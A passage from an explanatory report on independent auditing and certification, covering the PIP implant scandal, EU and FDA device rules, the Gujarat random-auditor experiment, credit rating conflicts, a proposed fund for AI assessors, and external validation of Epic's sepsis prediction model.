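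In May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It found that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have revealed the fraud. The court also found that both lower courts had made mistakes. Judges in Aix had blamed TÜV for sales from April 2001, before the fraud began. Judges in Paris had held that TÜV had no duty to make surprise visits until September 2006, even though the gel records had looked wrong before then. The Cour de cassation sent the cases to an appeal court in Lyon to work out the consequences. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further French rulings from 2024 that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections.

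The resulting standard gave certifiers an incentive to examine less. A notified body had to follow up on warning signs, but it had no general duty to open the records in which it might find them. TÜV was at fault partly because its auditors had checked the purchasing department, so an auditor who looked at less could have had a better defence.

### What the 2017 regulation changed

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has applied since May 2021. Several of its provisions seem to respond to what went wrong at PIP. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product or of what is on the production line. For class III devices, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the quantities in the finished devices. Comparing these quantities would have caught PIP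 in 2004. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not attend audits at the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

PIP used the industrial gel for more than seven years, so a surprise visit every five years would probably have interrupted the fraud. But the fraud could still have lasted several years, and a great many women received implants each year. The check on quantities is probably more valuable than the surprise visit, because it can be part of any annual audit.

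The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. The national authority used to assess an applicant largely on its own, but experts from the European Commission and other member states now take part. Existing notified bodies had to apply again under the new rules. Notified bodies also need more in-house clinical expertise. For some high-risk implants, an independent panel of experts can comment on a notified body's assessment before the body issues a certificate.

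Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, but they can shop around less freely. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew before a decision or that another body refused. This makes a failed test harder to hide, but a manufacturer can still choose a body with a reputation for leniency.

### Scarce certifiers and another reform

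The stricter system soon ran short of capacity. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes several extensions of the regulation's transition periods to bottlenecks at notified bodies. Manufacturers and their lawyers have an interest in lighter rules, but governments describe the same problem. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), says that shortages began once the new rules applied and that critical devices left the market.

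A shortage of certifiers makes it easier for a notified body to refuse a certificate, because one with a long queue can replace a lost client. But it also leaves less time for each file. And if a safe device leaves the market because nobody was free to renew its certificate, the system's rigor doesn't help the patients who need that device.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed another revision. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), it would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic, risk-based reviews by notified bodies. Manufacturers could also rely more on clinical data from equivalent devices and on evidence that does not come from patients. According to the Council's report, notified bodies would also have more flexibility over how and how often they audit. The proposal would tighten only the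 supervision of notified bodies.

MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, supports the proposal's general direction and particularly praises open-ended certificates. Governments also welcome much of the proposal, but several worry about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Some object to cutting fees for small manufacturers, because notified bodies, some of which are also small companies, depend on that income to pay for their checks.

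The revision is not yet law. As of June 2026, the Council had not agreed on a position, and the European Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted a narrower regulation on 4 May to make the work of notified bodies more predictable and consistent. Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* describes an earlier draft, which covered deadlines, price quotations and the transparency of costs. AI devices will also have to meet the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* says these rules will apply to most AI devices from 2 August 2028.

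### What FDA clearance means for an AI device

Shermatov and colleagues downloaded the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices in December 2025. The list contained 1,247 devices, of which 956 were for radiology. About 94% of the devices had come through the 510(k) route.

The FDA has judged the great majority of these products substantially equivalent to a predicate for a stated use. This is a real check, since the company has to submit evidence and the FDA can refuse. But 510(k) clearance does not require prospective human testing, in which researchers follow new patients as doctors use the device. A company may be able to rely on old scans whose diagnoses are already known. Clearance therefore does not establish that patients do better when doctors use the software, or that it will work as well with a particular hospital's scanners and patients as it did in testing.

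A hospital that wants to judge the evidence for itself can read the summary that the FDA publishes for each device. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 of these summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles. These include fairness (for example, results for different groups of patients), robustness (such as tests with noisy or missing data) and universality, which includes external validation, or testing a model on data from places or people that were not part of its development.

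Their headline figure, that 24.7% of summaries had no evidence on any of the six principles, covers only the 519 summaries they analysed in full. They had already excluded 586 others for containing no relevant evidence. If those are included, 714 of the 1,105 summaries (65%) had nothing on any principle. Only 174 offered evidence of universality, which is a third of the 519 but less than a sixth of the total. The first screening relied largely on keywords, so it may have missed evidence that companies described in unusual terms, although the researchers also read summaries without keywords as a check.

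Reporting did not clearly improve over the period. The share of analysed summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The FDA may have seen results that the public summary omits, so a gap does not prove that the company skipped the test. However, a hospital still cannot use the omitted results.

### Recalls of AI devices

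For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which were caused by errors in diagnosis or measurement. A recall does not necessarily take a product off the market; for software, it may mean a correction.

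Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures in AI products. Some devices had many recalls, however, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. By the study's estimate, 96.6% of devices had no recalls in their first year.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the rest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Validation may explain the difference by catching faults before a product reaches patients, but companies that validate their products may also be more careful in other ways. The study also relied on public summaries, so some devices in the "no validation" group may have had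 unpublished tests.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues wonder whether investors push these companies to launch too early. A simpler explanation is that large companies sell more units and have more customers to report faults. Recall data include only faults that somebody notices and reports, so a device that misses tumours in a few hospitals may never appear in the database. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked the US health department about the findings, a spokesperson said it could not confirm the numbers.

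Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective tests or issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. An expiry date would give manufacturers a reason to collect evidence from hospitals after the sale, when early faults tend to appear. The European Commission proposes to remove the expiry date from European certificates and rely on the notified body's periodic reviews to find the same faults.

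## The Gujarat experiment: auditors not chosen or paid by the firm they audit

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which missed PIP's fraud, but nobody can tell from one scandal how much that arrangement mattered. A better test is to change who picks and pays the auditor at some firms, leave other firms alone and compare the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

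### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator also punished factories, cutting off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

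But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

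- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

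Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system, without warning the factories' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with fresh measurements in both groups.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but when the colleges checked, 59% of their readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. A number just under the limit keeps a factory out of trouble without looking suspiciously good, and an auditor can write it down without measuring anything.

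The pattern was similar across all the air and water pollutants:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also made a clean report much more informative. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of over-limit readings under the old system and 14% under the new one, so the likelihood ratio of a clean report rose from about 1.5 to 7.

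In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was more likely to report violations at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also had emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped.

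The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. They were also the most likely to be punished. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, under 10% were. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to punishment.

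### Which change made the difference?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together at the same factories, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Testing each separately would have taken many more factories. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Re-measurement deters little while factories can still reward leniency with next year's contract, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the work.

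Bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Auditors under the new system had been reporting gradually lower pollution levels, but the levels they reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the bonuses started. The bonuses probably helped, although the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed for only one group at the same time.

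An Italian reform comes closer to testing the effect of assignment alone. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) studied 5,603 municipalities whose mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their budgets. From December 2012, as each auditor's three-year term ended, a computer drew the next one from a public list. The auditors' duties and the rules on their pay stayed the same. Compared with towns still waiting for the change, towns with a randomly drawn auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their net budget surplus by 8%. They did this by collecting more property tax, not by cutting spending.

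Even this reform did more than change who chose the auditors, because it also brought almost 14,000 newcomers into the pool. In small towns, the newcomers accounted for most of the effect. But larger towns, which could receive only auditors with previous municipal experience, also improved. Random assignment therefore seems to be useful without the rest of the Gujarat package, at least where the fee already covers the work.

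### Readings and judgements

The Gujarat auditors' work was unusually easy to check. Someone else could return to the same pipe a few days later, measure the same pollutant the same way and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests can also be checked by repeating them. For example, a second assessor could send the triage assistant the same 500 patient messages and count the missed emergencies again.

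It is much harder to check a judgement that a laboratory's safeguards would stop a determined attacker, or that a test covered the right dangers. Two honest experts may disagree about these questions, and a bonus for matching the second expert would encourage the first to guess the second's opinion. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors will misreport plain facts to please a client and that different incentives can largely stop them, but weaker evidence that the same incentives would improve expert judgement. The Italian results are encouraging because municipal auditors exercise a good deal of judgement, but Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not whether the auditors' opinions were correct.

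Auditing in Gujarat was also very poor before the experiment, since many auditors were apparently inventing their readings. If AI assessors already run the tests they report, there is less false reporting to remove.

### Credit ratings and the limits on consulting

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade how likely the securities were to repay investors. A bank that did not get the top grade, triple-A, from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the present market for AI evaluation, in which companies choose and pay their evaluators.

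The agencies had a lot of business to lose. The chairman of the official inquiry into the crisis said that Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. In 2006, Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 9,029 mortgage securities. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* reports that Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, blamed much of the failure on issuers paying for ratings and shopping around for them.

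Research cited by Duflo and colleagues supports Fons. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. But Kane (2020), an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, recalls that a Senate report blamed mathematical models built on inadequate data as well as conflicts of interest. An independent agency using the same models could have made many of the same mistakes.

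The practice continued after the crisis. *SEC report on credit rating agencies* (2011) found that seven of the ten registered agencies, including the three largest, still relied mainly on fees from issuers, and that two of the other three were moving that way. Congress had asked the SEC to study a system in which a separate body would assign agencies to certain products. According to the law firm Orrick, the resulting report of December 2012 weighed this option against two others and recommended a roundtable as the next step.

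Congress had already tried a narrower remedy for auditors of company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. An accounting firm that earns more from advising a client than from auditing it has more to lose from a critical audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule that would bar AI assessors from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Assessors would then have no large consulting contract to protect, but they could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year. Sarbanes-Oxley has the same gap, since companies still choose and pay their auditors.

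### A common fund for AI assessors

Kalkar and colleagues propose to close this gap with a compulsory fund. The law would require the companies that build the most capable AI models to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much assessment their models are likely to need. Firms that use other companies' models would contribute later, as the system grew to cover them. A fund administrator would collect the money, choose the assessors and pay them.

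Assessors would first have to qualify for a particular kind of work, then submit a plan to bid for each assignment. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would select one, comparing prices only among plans that were technically good enough. A company could object to an assessor over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. The assessor would be paid for completing stages of the work, such as collecting the data and delivering the final report, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

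Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeating assessments, responding to incidents and retesting systems. Neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto this work. Without this reserve, a regulator that doubted a clean report might have to ask the company to pay for a second assessment. The rest of the fund would pay for ordinary assessments, public reporting, administration, and grants for new assessors and shared test methods.

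The proposal differs from the Gujarat system in how it assigns, pays and checks assessors. A committee would choose among bids, although it could rotate assignments when several assessors qualified. Assessors would get no bonus for accuracy, which is sensible where nobody knows the right answer. An oversight body would review some assessments at random, but the reserve would pay for repeat tests only when there were documented grounds for them. An assessor who reported that everything was fine might never provide such grounds. Repeating a random share of the repeatable tests would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

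### Cost, speed, expertise and capture

The new audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, though under the old system auditors often submitted reports without taking the measurements. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory in total and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

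South Korea's experience is less encouraging. Under a reform that took effect in 2018, a listed company that has chosen its own financial auditor for six years must accept one designated by the authorities for the next three. The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views* reports that average audit fees rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. The reform also set standard audit hours, which may have contributed to the increase. Researchers working for the Korean regulator found no clear improvement in audit quality, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. One measure of possible profit manipulation improved in the year before a new auditor arrived, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. Companies argue that the prospect of a new auditor would have had this effect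 whoever chose it. They may be right, in which case compulsory rotation alone could achieve some of the benefit for less money.

Assignment could also be too slow for AI. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, and a committee could spend much of that time comparing bids. Drawing names from a list of qualified assessors would be faster. About 20% of the auditors drawn first for Italian municipalities refuse the job, but a computer draws three names for each post, and fewer than 3% of municipalities have needed a second draw.

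A quick draw may produce an assessor who does not understand the system. Korean companies make this complaint about designated auditors in The Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*. Italy addresses the problem by requiring more experience for larger towns. An auditor for a town of 15,000 people or more needs ten years as a certified accountant and two previous municipal appointments. The latest version of Vannutelli's paper reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise, which suggests that expertise matters. But Italy has over 150,000 registered accountants, while there may be only a few teams in the world that can test an AI model for a certain danger. If there are three, and two have worked for the model's developer, only one is left to draw.

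Finally, companies that cannot choose their assessors may try to influence the body that does. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping companies and assessors off the administrator's governing body, having a public body approve the administrator's budget, and publishing a yearly audit of its accounts. These rules would make such influence harder, but politicians can change them. In December 2019, large Italian municipalities used budget negotiations with the national government to win back the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

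Since 2015, software has matched auditors with factories at random across Gujarat, which has kept politics out of individual assignments. 3ie, which funded the experiment, attributes the reform partly to broad agreement among factories, auditors and officials that the old system was not working. AI companies may be less willing to agree that the way their systems are tested now is not working.

India's national government adopted rules in August 2025 that also provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. At the end of that year, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the scheme. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that the rules leave gaps in jurisdiction and transparency, which could damage the auditors' credibility even if they are assigned at random.

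## The Epic sepsis model: what a hospital found when it tested a vendor's product

Hospitals can also test AI products themselves. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a tool that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the tool. In 2021 the researchers reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital.

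### A warning that came with the records system

About one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell when a patient is developing sepsis. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, so hospitals have good reason to want a tool meant to give earlier warnings.

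Epic Systems makes electronic health record software, which hospitals use to store notes, test results and prescriptions. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software. The model is a statistical formula that uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Epic is therefore both the developer and the integrator, and the hospital is the deployer.

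Epic developed and checked the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company's documents list an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks such pairs correctly has an AUC of 1.

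Epic posted accuracy figures on a website for its customers, but no independent group published a check of them for three years. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The Michigan researchers described their study as the first independent validation.

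The Michigan study was an external validation, because Epic had built the model without data from Michigan's patients. It was also a local validation, meaning a test on the patients of a hospital that uses the product. An external validation in Boston may show that a model works outside the places where it was developed, but a hospital in rural Ohio still needs a local validation to learn how well the model works there.

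### 6,971 alerts and 843 cases

The researchers reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores from before the onset of sepsis with what later happened to the patients. The AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported.

Michigan's hospital had set its threshold at 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the hospitalisations divided as follows:

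| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the 6,971 flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis (12%), so staff had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

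The model raised many alerts but still missed most cases of sepsis. It flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio of an alert was only about 1.9. Because patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to 1, most alerts were false. An alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it to 5.4%.

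Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. In 660 of the 843 cases, the patient received antibiotics in good time anyway. Doctors had been slow to treat the other 183 patients, or one for every 38 alerts.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers identified sepsis cases differently. Epic used billing codes, which the hospital enters to get paid. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that departments and hospitals bill differently, so these codes are an unreliable record of who was ill. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of the federal agencies.

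Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. It may learn much less about the patients whose sepsis doctors miss, who would benefit most from a warning.

The timing of alerts mattered a great deal. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Because antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, the patient's score jumps at 12:15 and triggers an alert. At 1:00 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. The model appears to have detected sepsis 45 minutes early, but the doctor already suspected it 15 minutes before the alert.

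Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from cases like this. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and scored the same model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
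| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last cut-off, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. This row may understate the model's ability a little, because the record contains less information early in a stay. Each patient's score was also the highest one before the cut-off, so patients whom doctors treated quickly had fewer chances to reach a high score. But the cut-off matters in practice, because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had begun tests or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

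Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had used different definitions. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors reported pollution readings that bore little relation to factories' emissions. An honest auditor who repeated Epic's test with Epic's definitions would probably have confirmed Epic's figures. A customer found the problem by instead checking whether the alerts gave its doctors useful information in time.

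### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It said that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one to reduce false alarms. The company also pointed to the 183 patients its model might have caught in time.

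The point about thresholds is correct, but it doesn't account for the model's poor results. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than two thirds of the cases. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, because it measures how well the scores rank patients. The threshold tested was also the one Michigan's hospital used for its own alerts.

Epic also denied that the model was secret, pointing out that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and its inputs. Most AI developers disclose less. This access helped customers that had statisticians, but it did not make any results public. The Michigan researchers complained of a growing stock of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

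According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* (2021), Singh asked people not to mock Epic and praised it for letting hospitals run their own models inside its software. But Singh argued that Epic's models need more scrutiny than most because the company controls the platform on which competing models have to run.

### A better model that still needs local testing

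In 2022 Epic released a second version that dealt with several of these criticisms. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, Michigan's among them. This time the outside results agreed with the developer's. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions from before doctors had recognised sepsis, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold at the score that would catch 60%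 of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. A hospital also cannot predict from its AUC what share of its alerts will be right. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

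The last row of the table shows a limitation of the new model. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan this removed almost a third of all cases. All four systems had also retrained the model before using it, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

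Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored every adult patient, but the hospitals did not show doctors the scores. Such a silent test is safe for patients and prevents the alerts from influencing the treatment that researchers later use to judge them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. For the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

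The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. About 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits after which the patient went home, and few of these patients had sepsis. A model can fairly easily rank a person with a sprained ankle below one with a dangerous infection. For patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under the middle definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89. A developer could therefore raise its headline figure considerably by including more low-risk patients.

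Hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence against the first version. Wong and colleagues report that Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Michigan itself relied on the first version for alerts until it switched, apparently in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results. It may have judged a weak warning to be better than none. But Michigan had good access to the evidence, expert testers and little reason to flatter Epic, and it still did not replace the model quickly after the bad result.

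### How many hospitals test their models

Michigan, unlike most hospitals, has a medical school with researchers who want to publish studies like this one. To retrain the second version, staff at Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to their own records and supply data from about 250,000 encounters. They then had to extract the results, settle on a definition of sepsis and check a sample of records by hand.

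In a 2025 Health Affairs study, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of American hospitals to find out how common local testing is. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias, such as worse predictions for one racial group than for another. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test, MedTech Dive reports, but 79% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some from the company that supplied their records software. Hospitals that relied heavily on vendors were therefore often less able to check the vendors' claims.

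A federal analysis that adds the 2024 survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues' *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), shows some improvement:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI | 66% | 71% |
| Of these, tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored all or most models after installation | not asked | 58% |

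These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 replied, and the person who answered was typically the chief information officer, who has some reason to present the hospital as careful. A hospital could also report a brief look at a few dozen records as an evaluation, just as it could a study of 38,000 hospitalisations. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report testing.

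Hospitals have more to test each year. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the previous year's rate. Hospitals that used any AI used it for an average of nine purposes. The most common was software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Such software is harder to test than a sepsis score, because the hospital has no correct set of notes to compare with the software's unless somebody writes one.

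An editorial published with the Michigan study anticipated this difficulty. It called for health systems to employ data scientists who could check models locally, but warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models. Developers would then have to publish more about how their models perform, or provide code and data so that others could check them.

### A plan for shared laboratories

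Hospitals could share the work of testing models if few can do it well alone. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a network of laboratories that would evaluate health AI by common standards. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of hospitals, technology companies and others, took up the idea. CHAI wanted the laboratories to examine a model before use, during installation and afterwards, outside any government approval process. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* (2024), CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected in March 2024 that about 30 laboratories would open that year, and he promised public report cards on the models.

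One laboratory could test a model on records from several hospitals and publish the result, which a rural clinic could read for free. A laboratory that tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model could have found that the scores depended heavily on doctors' own orders, a weakness that would probably have appeared at any hospital.

But critics doubted that the laboratories would be impartial. CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group. The investment firm a16z and others argued that these incumbents would control which new products reached the market, and Republican members of Congress raised a similar concern in June 2024. The investors also had money at stake, since they back start-ups that would have faced the tests, but a company still should not help run the laboratory that judges its competitors.

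CHAI's own funding may also have created a conflict of interest. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that some start-ups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are not public, but if CHAI earns more when these companies sell more, it has a reason to want favourable tests. When about 80 people from member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who would pay for the tests and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest.

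The third objection was that a result from one place may not apply in another. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* acknowledges that a national network could approve models that poorly fit a local provider's needs and ways of working. It adds that small hospitals would be at a disadvantage if every provider ran its own laboratory, and that laboratories run by large developers would be ethically awkward. The later results for Epic's second version support the worry about local fit. A shared laboratory could have correctly reported that the new model was better than the old one, but it could not have told Michigan to set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37.

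CHAI certified a testing partnership for the first time in 2025. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, provided a secure environment where developers could run heart failure models on anonymised records from two medical schools, in New York and Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* notes that the partnership could test a model on nationally representative data but could not validate it for a particular hospital.

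### What became of the laboratories

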